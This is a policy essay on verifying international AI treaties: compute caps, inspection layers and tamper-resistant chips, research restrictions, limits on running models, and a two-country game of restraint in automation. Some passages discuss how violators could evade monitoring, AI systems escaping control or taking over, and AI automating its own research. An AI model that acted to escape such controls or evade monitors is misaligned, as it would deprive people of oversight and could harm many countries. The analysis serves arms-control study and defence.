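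Suppose a company declares that one of its data centres spent a month training a small model and answering customers' questions with another. To verify these declared uses, inspectors need to check that the training and the answers were produced as the company described. They also need to check that the models, data and code obey the rules, which might mean checking the FLOP total or running safety tests. To rule out undeclared uses, they need to establish that the data centre did no other large job that month and that the company has no other large collection of chips.

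A cheat needs only one of these four checks to fail and will presumably choose the weakest. If inspectors have a 99 per cent chance of spotting a false declaration but a 10 per cent chance of finding a hidden site, the system as a whole is about 10 per cent reliable against someone who can build a hidden site. Adding different methods to the same check works the other way. Three independent methods that would each catch a violation half the time will together catch it with probability

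1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 per cent.

Baker and colleagues therefore look for methods that can cover all four checks, and propose six such layers:

| Layer | What it observes | Main strength | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | Code, models and data inside the chip | The fullest view of what the chip does | Flaws are hard to repair, and rivals may distrust the maker | Commercial versions exist, but a treaty needs much stronger ones |
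| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Some versions fit existing chips | The most thorough versions need redesigned hardware | Needs engineering and testing |
| Analog sensors | Power use, heat and electromagnetic signals | Fit existing chips | Imprecise, and the analysis needs separate trusted computers | Methods of analysis are unfinished |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know and choose to report | Simple, with many precedents | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Could start soon |
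| Interviews | What staff reveal when inspectors question them | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | People, communications and computer networks | May work without the other side's cooperation | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | Already in use for other weapons |

The technical layers have to work without exposing trade secrets. One solution is a small, jointly guarded computing centre. The inspecting side supplies and protects the machines, so it can trust the results. The inspected side controls every cable and person leaving the room, so little more than a "pass" or "fail" gets out. Several of the methods depend on such a centre, and building one is a substantial project.

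### Inside the data centre

A chip with two existing security features, secure boot and Confidential Computing, could issue a certificate for each model it trains, recording the code and data used. Secure boot lets the chip start only with approved system software. Confidential Computing lets two parties put encrypted data into a program that both have read, then receive a signed result without seeing each other's data. The UK's AI Security Institute has used some of this technology in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

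Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions of these security features would withstand attacks by a determined government. Chipmakers compete on speed and release dates, which leaves less time for security, and researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' security features. Software updates cannot repair most hardware flaws, so fixing them can mean replacing the chips. Replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

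Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure built-in meters for FLOP, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely. If the companies had started in April 2026, when Ansari published the review, such meters would become common between late 2031 and 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make the plan harder to enforce because it relies on a narrow supply chain.

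External devices avoid some of this delay. A network tap copies a random sample of the data moving around a cluster, and analysts look for traffic that does not fit the declared work. Capturing everything that passes between individual chips would require changes to equipment that manufacturers often build into the same package as the chips. Taps placed further from the chips are easier to install but capture less.

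Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, place theirs at the edge of the data centre. The device computes a "hash" of everything that enters or leaves, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the contents. Inspectors receive only the fingerprints. Later they choose some at random, and the company must produce the matching data for examination in a secure facility. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks find at least one with probability

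1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96 per cent,

however much traffic there was in total. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The device watches for the results of undeclared work on their way out. It does not prevent the work itself, and somebody still has to guard the building to make sure that all traffic passes through it.

Analog sensors give a rougher picture. Analysts use a site's power consumption to estimate how much computing its chips did, then subtract the amount that the declared work should have taken. A large remainder suggests an undeclared job. Inspectors test the declarations by rerunning randomly chosen pieces of the work on trusted chips and checking whether the results approximately match. Accurate measurements might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean manufacturing and installing millions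 of them. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but have a larger margin of error.

### People who would know

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in the published credits for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and those lists leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centres. A formal programme could give staff regular private meetings with inspectors, so that an employer could not quietly cut off contact. It could also let staff see enough of the company's declaration to tell if it was false.

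Financial rewards can also encourage whistleblowers to come forward. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For people in authoritarian countries, an offer of asylum that includes their families may matter more than money.

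Interviews with staff have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to question people at the facilities they visit. Interviews can expose a shared lie because the people telling it may contradict one another. Better lie detectors would make interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, because governments could easily abuse them.

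Intelligence agencies would look for violations whether or not a treaty mentioned intelligence gathering. The IAEA has often learned about secret nuclear work from national agencies, and arms control treaties from SALT I to New START forbade each side to interfere with the other's monitoring. Countries without strong agencies could probably count on the United States and China to watch each other, but would find it harder to judge an accusation when the evidence was secret.

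These three layers also protect the technical ones, since large-scale tampering with chips or sensors would require accomplices. They weaken, though, as AI takes over the work. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could require AI systems that do engineering to refuse to help with violations and to report them. But this would rely on AI systems behaving as their designers intend, and doubts about that are the main reason for having a compute agreement.

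Experts disagree about how much of this is ready to use. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working beside company staff, with access to records and hardware, could already make unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide. Ansari also considers physical inspection usable now, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that more access can often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and expect that determined states could defeat the technical layers until much more research and testing is done.

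The optimistic view seems right about known laboratories and data centres, provided that governments let inspectors in. It is less convincing about hidden sites, because inspectors can't visit a site without knowing where it is.

No combination of layers would remove all doubt, so the parties would also need a way to handle ambiguous evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then investigating the particular site, and if necessary demanding that the owner temporarily pause the cluster.

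### A second processor in a sealed box

The most ambitious proposed device is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a protective enclosure with a second, simpler "guarantee processor". Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor. Baker and colleagues class flexHEG as a type of network tap, although it would sit much closer to the chip than most taps.

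To show that a developer has respected a cap, each guarantee processor would keep a record of its chip's calculations and sign it with a secret key. The processors in a cluster would combine their records into a single statement, such as "this model took less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train". A rival government could check the signature without learning the exact total or anything about the model's design. If sensors detected an attempt to open the enclosure, the device would erase its key and could no longer sign anything. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the processor needs a reliable clock, because some guarantees depend on time.

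The same device could enforce rules as well as check them. It might block a training run above the cap, or require permission from several governments at regular intervals. Chip owners might also have to install updates, perhaps every three months, to keep their chips working. Being able to update the rules is useful when thresholds need frequent revision, but it makes control over the rules very valuable.

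Both sides must therefore trust the design. If China designed the processors in Chinese data centres, the United States might suspect that they were signing false statements. If the United States designed them, China might fear that the processors would leak its secrets or shut down its chips in a crisis. Aarne and Petrie mention a similar suspicion, the long-standing speculation that the American National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards.

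To build trust in the security hardware, experts from both sides could examine an existing design, preferably one with published plans. They could instead design a new one together and justify every choice to each other, which would make it harder to insert a hidden weakness. If the two sides could not cooperate that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor for the same device, which would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. Duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from, say, 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent.

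Each side could build the enclosures that protect the other's chips, which would give it a strong reason to build them well. The same arrangement would not work for the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw in it might let the side that designed it restrict the other side's chips.

Trusting a chip's design is not enough if the factory may depart from it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that concluded no single technique can sufficiently assure a chip's integrity against a highly capable adversary. Their device avoids this problem by letting each side watch the signals, so neither has to trust the other's processor. Aarne and Petrie rely on overlapping precautions, including inspectors in the factory, independent testing, and random assignment of finished devices to customers.

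They would also take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, and examine it in great detail. If a batch contains n altered devices and inspectors sample a fraction p, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001 and 1,000 altered devices, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. It rises to 95 per cent with 3,000 altered devices and falls below 10 per cent with 100. The calculation also assumes that the examination detects every altered device in the sample. If it detects only half, the effective sampling rate falls to one in 2,000 and the chance of finding at least one of 1,000 drops to 39 per cent.

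Sampling is therefore a good way to enforce a cap on large training runs, because a violator would need thousands of altered chips, but it is poor at catching violations that need only a few. Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device might be enough for someone to take a powerful model out of the protected system.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the flexHEG is feasible, though early ones may have to compromise on security and the complexity of the rules. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still listed flexHEG verification among the mechanisms without a working prototype.

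### Checking what researchers are working on

The MIRI draft's restrictions on research are harder to check than its restrictions on chips, because a new training method may exist only as a few lines of code, and someone can devise it without a data centre. In June 2026, Scher, the draft's lead author, catalogued 28 mechanisms that might help.

Most ideas need testing, which uses chips. But Scher cites a study which found that about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two models with published weights, were developed with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The MIRI draft would leave clusters twice that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

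There are some reasons to think this research could be limited. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to improve the most advanced models eventually need more chips. Scher estimates that perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Making the research illegal would also deter most companies and investors. Scher guesses that research effort might fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but admits that the figure is speculative.

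AI companies would have to declare themselves and accept close supervision. Inspectors could work permanently at the companies, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect the company's other secrets. But inspectors would need to know that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had manipulated the system. Companies might also have to register research plans in advance, which would make it harder for those that broke the rules to plead ignorance.

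Monitoring large data centres provides another check. A secret group might invent a better training method using a few chips, but it would need many more to get the full benefit. A whitelist of training methods, like the one in the MIRI draft, would keep the new method off registered chips. This would make the invention much less useful even if inspectors never found the group, unless the group also had a large hidden cluster.

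Scher would rely mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find secret projects. Inspectors might also get the right to search suspected sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes such a right, but no country has used it.

Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, and automating AI research would make it worse. A secret project now needs both chips and skilled people, and either can reveal it. Once AI systems can do the research, it may need only chips. The remedy would be to keep such systems from spreading or to stop monitored chips from running them, but no test can yet show that a model cannot do AI research.

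Scher also warns that governments could use the tools for monitoring research for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. Counting chips and measuring their power use reveal much less about individuals than reading researchers' messages and code. If an agreement depends heavily on research restrictions, governments therefore have to justify far more intrusion and get weaker evidence of compliance.

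### Thousands of chips for months

Baker and colleagues limit their claims to large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of leading AI chips running for several months. Below that scale, inspectors would have many more computers to examine, and the measurements might not be precise enough.

The MIRI draft requires more than this. Three thousand H100s running for three months at 40 per cent of full speed perform about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nine times the draft's cap. Small errors also matter at very large sites. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, so even if inspectors account for 99 per cent of its work, the remaining 1 per cent is enough for a training run at the cap. Analog sensors would therefore suit a treaty with a high threshold much better than one that tries to hold AI well below its present level. The draft would have to rely more on inspectors,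 detailed logs and a nearly complete register of chips.

Neither Baker and colleagues nor Aarne and Petrie expect verification to restrict a particular capability forever, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They think it could govern the newest and most powerful systems and give governments time to prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. That may be enough if the danger comes from whoever has the most computing power, but not if a model above some fixed level of capability could escape control wherever it was built.

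The limit on scale matters even more for an integration agreement. The methods could in principle cover inference as well as training, but only for workloads that use thousands of chips for months. A ministry may need very few chips to run a trained model that drafts its decisions. Baker and colleagues think that chip security features and network taps might eventually extend to small-scale use of frontier models, but that the other layers probably would not. Records of chip use also would not show whether officials read the drafts before signing them.

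## What training limits leave untouched, and whether limits on running models would reach it

A cap on training compute limits what new models can do but not how widely people use existing ones. Scher and colleagues deliberately let existing models keep running under their MIRI draft. Once it took effect, a bank that had automated half its back office could automate the rest, and a ministry that had never used AI could start.

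Limiting training while leaving existing models running is a reasonable way to prevent AI takeover. Existing models have not seized control of anything, and a treaty's members would give up far less by leaving them running than by switching them off. But gradual disempowerment may not require stronger models if existing ones can already do enough of the work that gives people leverage.

### What present models could take over

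The best-known measure of what models can do is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. A year has room for 3.3 such doublings, which multiply the horizon by

2³·³ ≈ 10.

The date of signing therefore matters a great deal. A cap that began now would leave models with a 27-hour horizon in circulation. If the trend held, one that began a year later would leave models with a horizon of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

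A model with a long time horizon may still be unable to replace the person who normally does such tasks. METR gives three reasons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The professionals whose working times set the scale start with no knowledge of the project, so models are compared with new hires. The tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. And most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing results that no program can score. Models did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

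METR's November tests included more of this kind of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have made fast progress in coding and mathematics partly because a computer can check the answers, which it can't do for a choice of research direction.

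Routine office work may be easier to hand over than these results suggest. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and much clerical work is like that. An insurer whose claims take forty minutes each needs a model that almost never fails at forty-minute tasks, not one with a 27-hour horizon. Models are also often consistent in which tasks they get right. When METR tested a GPT-5 agent on tasks near its horizon of about two and a quarter hours, the agent succeeded every time on roughly a third of them, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. An employer who learns which tasks a model always gets right can hand those over and keep people for everything else.

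Tests on real jobs also suggest partial replacement. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models their research group's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. When their colleague Anson Ho tried to automate his own job in February, AI failed every task.

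Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more sceptical. He compared extrapolations of METR's results with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their internal research. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a good reason not to read a benchmark horizon as a forecast of job losses, though it might be narrower in a claims office, because research is unusually messy.

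AI companies have gone furthest in using their own products. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. By Anthropic's estimate, however, Claude led only 26 per cent of research and development in August, so writing code is evidently a different job from deciding what to build. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez 2026) describes Anthropic's study of its own workforce, which found that by August its AI agents were working six hours for every hour their human colleagues worked. Over roughly the same period, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent. Anthropic is a single company and an enthusiastic user of its own products, but this change in hiring is the sort of effect an integration agreement would be meant to address, and no new training cap would have affected it.

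Use of AI agents is spreading to employers other than OpenAI. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who were not software developers. Uptake was still lower and more uneven outside OpenAI than inside it.

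The evidence for whole economies is much weaker. The economist Jason Furman wrote in November 2026 that the signs of productivity gains from AI were "debatable and not large", and Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. This lag could mean that the models are less useful than their scores suggest, or that most employers have barely begun to reorganise around them. In the second case, much automation would still follow a halt in training.

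### More copies of the same models

The number of AI agents that can run at once depends on chips and software, and it can grow without any new training. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run agents increased 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power increased 2.6-fold. If the faster rate continued for two years, the same models could run in

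4.6 × 4.6 ≈ 21

times as many copies.

Li's employer, Epoch AI, expects growth to slow, so 21 is more of a warning than a prediction. A separate estimate, from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, has capacity growing 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size. Slower assumptions still give large increases:

| Assumption about capacity to run agents | Multiple after two years |
|---|---|
| It grows 4.6-fold a year | 21 |
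| It grows 3.4-fold a year | 12 |
| It grows 2.6-fold a year, like raw computing power | 7 |
| It grows each year by the same amount as last year | 2.6 |

The growth in the last row does not depend on better chips or factories. If capacity was 1 a year ago and is 4.6 now, the industry added 3.6 in twelve months. Adding the same amount in each of the next two years would bring capacity to 11.8, or 2.6 times the present level. The MIRI draft would slow growth towards this rate because it restricts research on better chips. Growth would fall below this rate only if the governing council used its power to limit production.

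*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents could run on the chips that manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027. The estimate of chip production is based on projected shipments of the fast memory that AI chips need, which is the bottleneck in production. Those chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Because agents can work all 168 hours of the week, they would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would match the hours of 8 billion full-time workers.

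The calculation counts hours of work, and an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than a person's. Delays in building data centres could also delay the use of some of the chips. Li and Bye are unsure whether there will be enough work for so many agents. The calculation still shows that a shortage of machines need not stop present models from spreading, even if nobody trains another large one.

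### Whether a halt would protect jobs

MIRI's claim that a halt would also help with mass unemployment is partly right. Suppose that present models could do 30 per cent of the paid work in an economy and that employers have so far handed over 5 per cent. A halt in training would keep the share that models could do from rising to 60 or 90 per cent. People whose jobs depend on judgement that today's models lack would not face a stronger replacement every few months. Governments would also have time to change schools, taxes and benefits, which usually takes at least several years. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders could refuse to lift the restrictions until they had dealt with unemployment and the concentration of power.

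A halt would not stop employers from moving from 5 per cent to 30. MIRI's claim depends on the real figures, which nobody knows. A halt would prevent most of the unemployment that people fear if present models could take over only a tenth of paid work, but it would come too late to prevent the worst of it if they could take over half.

Employers are also still learning how to use the models they already have. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6 per cent of Codex users had adopted "skills", shared instructions for complicated workflows, and that more than 10 per cent managed at least three agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who gave Codex a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in six months. Better models probably account for part of that increase, but people can keep writing instructions and rearranging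 their work around an agent long after its training ends.

A cap on training might speed up adoption. AI companies that could no longer compete by training stronger models would put more effort into selling the ones they had, and customers would have less reason to wait for the next version. Companies could also turn chips from training to inference. To estimate possible revenue, Li and Bye conservatively assume that only 20 per cent of computing power serves paying users. If a halt moved half of the remaining 80 per cent to that purpose, the share serving paying users would triple to 60 per cent without any new chips.

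### When training limits are not enough against takeover

Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept that governments would have to control inference as well as training if somebody had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. They think the same about AI that can substantially automate AI development, because it could find more efficient algorithms and so make up for restrictions on hardware. Their draft concentrates on training in the hope of stopping development before such models exist.

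Frontier companies may already be close to it. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

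Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, if the main finding and MIRI's reasoning are right, a treaty signed today might need controls on inference from the beginning. Scher and colleagues warn that such controls would be more invasive.

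### Capping chips, licensing work and declaring uses

The bluntest control on inference would cap the total number of chips, which would slow every use of AI at once. The cap would start from a stock that is already large and very unequally distributed. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, January 2026). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

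Negotiators would need a different unit from the one they use for training. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each step of its output the chips have to read the model's weights from memory. Epoch AI works through the example of Kimi K2.6, a model with published weights that take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes

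500 × 10⁹ ÷ (576 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.0009 seconds.

The rack serves hundreds of users in the same pass, but it often waits for memory longer than it calculates. A cap in FLOP or H100-equivalents measures only calculation. By Li's figures, the number of agents the world could run per unit of computing power grew by a factor of 4.6 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.8 in one year. Owners who replaced old chips with new ones of the same total computing power could therefore have run many more agents without breaching such a cap.

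How much a chip cap would slow adoption depends on whether chips are scarce. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as supply, which would make a cap effective almost immediately. If there is instead a glut of chips, as Li and Bye fear, a cap at the present level might have no effect for some time.

A compute shortage would not necessarily protect the jobs that matter most for people's political influence. Epoch AI expects that the largest models would then go to the most productive uses, such as coding, while everyday users moved to smaller, cheaper ones. An army or a finance ministry could presumably outbid a school. A chip cap might therefore slow the adoption of AI in ordinary workplaces first and in the state last.

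Licensing would be more selective, since governments could allow monitored data centres to run only listed models, for listed customers or purposes. Restricting which models can run seems feasible at large sites, where inspectors would be checking declared work anyway. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows wide use of a frontier model only after testers have measured how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction.

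A declaration system would require less of operators in advance, since they would only have to report which models they ran and for whom. The MIRI draft already depends on a basic version of this, because its inspectors have to tell whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will eventually make finer distinctions, allowing more uses with fewer inspections. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from running a model, because a model in that stage of training produces a huge number of answers, as it does when serving customers.

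### What the records would show

A disability benefits office might use a model to draft its decisions on claims. For each claim, the model reads an 8,000-token file and writes a 1,000-token decision with reasons. In January, a clerk reads every draft, calls the applicant if something looks wrong, and sometimes overrules the model. By June, the office sends the drafts to applicants without review.

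Inspectors at the data centre could rerun some of the files to confirm which model did the work. They could also count the tokens and see which customer sent the files. They would find the same model, inputs and outputs in June as in January. Even if they read every word, a considerable intrusion on the applicants' privacy, they would not learn whether the model had advised or replaced the clerk.

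The amount of computing is also a poor guide to whether AI has replaced workers. If the clerk used to decide 40 claims a day, the model needs to write 40,000 tokens a day to do the same. Epoch AI calculates from reported figures that employees at Meta each used about a million output tokens a day, 25 times as many, and those employees still had their jobs. The median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in the previous November. A limit on tokens would mostly constrain workers who use AI heavily, and both a limit and a token tax could miss an office that no longer needed people.

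Timing is a better clue to whether a person is supervising. Dominguez reports that Claude spends 80 per cent of an interactive session at Anthropic waiting for a person to reply. Sessions without such pauses probably have nobody supervising them closely, so inspectors could check whether the pauses have disappeared. But a program can insert fake delays, and even a real pause doesn't show that the official thought about the decision before approving it. The waiting also gives employers a motive to remove the person, because an agent that is idle four-fifths of the time could in principle do five times as much if it never had to wait.

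Baker and colleagues point out that checking compliance with a technical rule is a separate problem from choosing a rule that achieves the policy's aim. This distinction is especially important for limits on running models. Inspectors could reliably enforce a rule such as "no ministry may use more than a billion tokens a month", and a ministry could comply while handing all its decisions to AI.

Inference records would still be useful alongside other evidence. If a ministry's use of AI rose tenfold while its staff fell by half, inspectors would have good grounds for a visit. But they would need payroll records to see the fall in staff, and they would have to ask applicants and former officials whether anyone still overruled the system.

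### Open weights and small clusters

Licences work best when a few companies control the models, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's knowledge. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* includes an October 2026 finding that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which one open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, with no human input.

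A training cap would help regulators control how models are used, because it would stop developers of open-weight models from catching up with the strongest existing models. Those models would stay with the companies that own them unless somebody stole or published the weights, so regulators could license their use. Regulators still could not control use of the models already in circulation, which are probably good enough for much routine office work.

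Nor do they need a large data centre. Kimi K2.6 is about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips in existence at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion of its output tokens a second, depending mainly on how much text each request contains. That is between about 150 and 5,900 tokens a second for each chip. A GB200 counts as roughly two and a half H100s, so a group of six stays under the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. In a day, six chips could produce between

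6 × 150 × 86,400 ≈ 78 million

and

6 × 5,900 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 billion

tokens. At the Meta rate of a million a day, that would serve somewhere between 78 and 3,100 employees. A small group would probably run less efficiently than a full rack, so the true range may be lower. But the benefits office needed only 40,000 tokens a day to replace a clerk. Even at the slowest speed, six chips could do the drafting of nearly two thousand such clerks.

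All of this would be legal under the draft and invisible to its inspectors. If 1 per cent of the 15 million H100-equivalents were in groups of 16, there would be more than 9,000 groups. Baker and colleagues leave computing on this scale out of their scheme partly to avoid intruding on small users. Lowering the limit to include it would bring inspectors into hospitals, universities and ordinary companies, and inspecting the chips there still wouldn't show them who made the decisions.

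## Why restraint in adopting AI depends on what other countries do

Without consulting any other country, a government can pass laws to keep people making decisions. It could require, for example, that a clerk decide every benefits claim or that a bank's loan officers be human. An international agreement on AI integration is worth negotiating only if such laws become too damaging for a country whose rivals have none.

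### The cost of going alone

Suppose that insurers in one country must pay a person $20 to read each claim, while insurers abroad use an AI system that does it for $1. The government can keep foreign insurers out of its home market, but it cannot make customers in other countries pay the extra $19, so its insurers lose their export business. Its software companies and engineering firms have the same problem. Tax revenue then grows more slowly than in rival countries, and so do the budgets for research and defence.

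*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025, first version) describes a more direct pressure on states. Countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation might lose ground to countries that give AI more power. If only some countries hold back, those whose people have the least say could end up with the strongest economies. The paper quotes MacInnes and colleagues, whose research on competition between states concludes that under such conditions "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

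Waiting to see what happens also has a drawback. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace. A country that automated its claims offices and later regretted it might find that it had trained no claims assessors for ten years.

### Two countries, two choices

A small model shows when a treaty would help. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Two identical countries each choose whether to restrain their use of AI or to automate freely. Automating brings a material gain, b, and costs the country h, the loss of its people's influence at home. A country that automates alone gains an additional g by capturing its rival's markets. A country that restrains alone loses c. Each country's result is:

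| Its own choice | If the other restrains | If the other automates |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 0 | −c |
| Automate | b + g − h | b − h |

Let b = 2, g = 3 and c = 4, so that only h varies:

| Loss of influence (h) | Both restrain | Both automate | Lone automator | Lone restrainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −2 | 1 | −4 |
| 5.5 | 0 | −3.5 | −0.5 | −4 |
| 7 | 0 | −5 | −2 | −4 |

When h is 4, automating is better whatever the other country does. It yields 1 instead of 0 if the other country restrains, and −2 instead of −4 if the other country automates. Both countries therefore automate and get −2, although each would get 0 if both restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to restrain won't solve it, because each country gains by breaking the promise even if the other keeps it.

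A treaty would have to add a penalty for cheating. If inspectors catch a violator with probability q, the penalty must be greater than 1/q to outweigh the gain of 1 from cheating. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the penalty must be greater than 4, which is as much as a country loses when it alone shows restraint. The chance of detection could well be that low, because rubber-stamping is hard to observe.

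When h is 5.5, a country whose rival restrains gets 0 by restraining and −0.5 by automating, so it does better by restraining if it trusts its rival. If the rival automates, the country does better by automating too, which yields −3.5 rather than −4. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each country wants to restrain as long as the other does, and credible checking is enough to keep both restrained. If p is the probability that the other country restrains, then restraint yields an expected −4(1 − p) and automating yields −0.5p − 3.5(1 − p). Restraint is better whenever p is above one half, so the checks don't have to be very good.

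When h is 7, each country refrains from automating even without a treaty, because automating makes it worse off whatever the other does. It might still want an agreement if its rival's h is lower. A rival with an h of 4 would automate, gaining 1 and leaving the first country at −4. If the two could measure their gains in the same units, both would be better off if the first country paid the rival an amount between 1 and 4 not to automate.

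With these values of b, g and c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when h is between 2 and 5, and an assurance game only when h is between 5 and 6. (Below 2, people lose so little that both countries are right to automate.) Checking alone would therefore solve the problem in a fairly narrow range of cases, though the range widens if falling behind hurts much more than getting ahead helps.

Nobody has measured h, and governments may act on too low a figure. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, points out that leaders may see the loss of sovereignty or markets as certain and immediate, and the harm from failing to coordinate as distant and uncertain. Leaders who halve a loss of 7 because it will come after they leave office act as if h were 3.5. They then face a prisoner's dilemma, even though restraint would be best for their country whatever its rival did.

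Countries also choose more than once, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose h is 4, countries choose again every year, and each holds back until it catches the other automating. A country that cheats gains 1 a year until its rival notices and loses 2 a year afterwards. If its leader counts each year for 90 per cent as much as the one before, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than about ten years. If the leader counts each year for only 70 per cent as much, a little over three years is enough.

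In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh found a similar effect in a much more detailed model of two competing AI companies. The companies continually choose how fast to develop their systems while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, both race. When it is intermediate, either racing or restraint can last, and when it is high, racing cannot last. A company that can hide its progress until release is harder to restrain, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

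For adoption, the delay could be long. A ministry might stop overruling its AI system years before anyone abroad found out.

### Harm that crosses borders

In the two-country model, h falls only on the country that automates. A country that holds back alone becomes poorer, but its people keep their influence at home. Holding back alone does not give the same protection against AI takeover, because an AI system that escapes control in one country can harm all the others.

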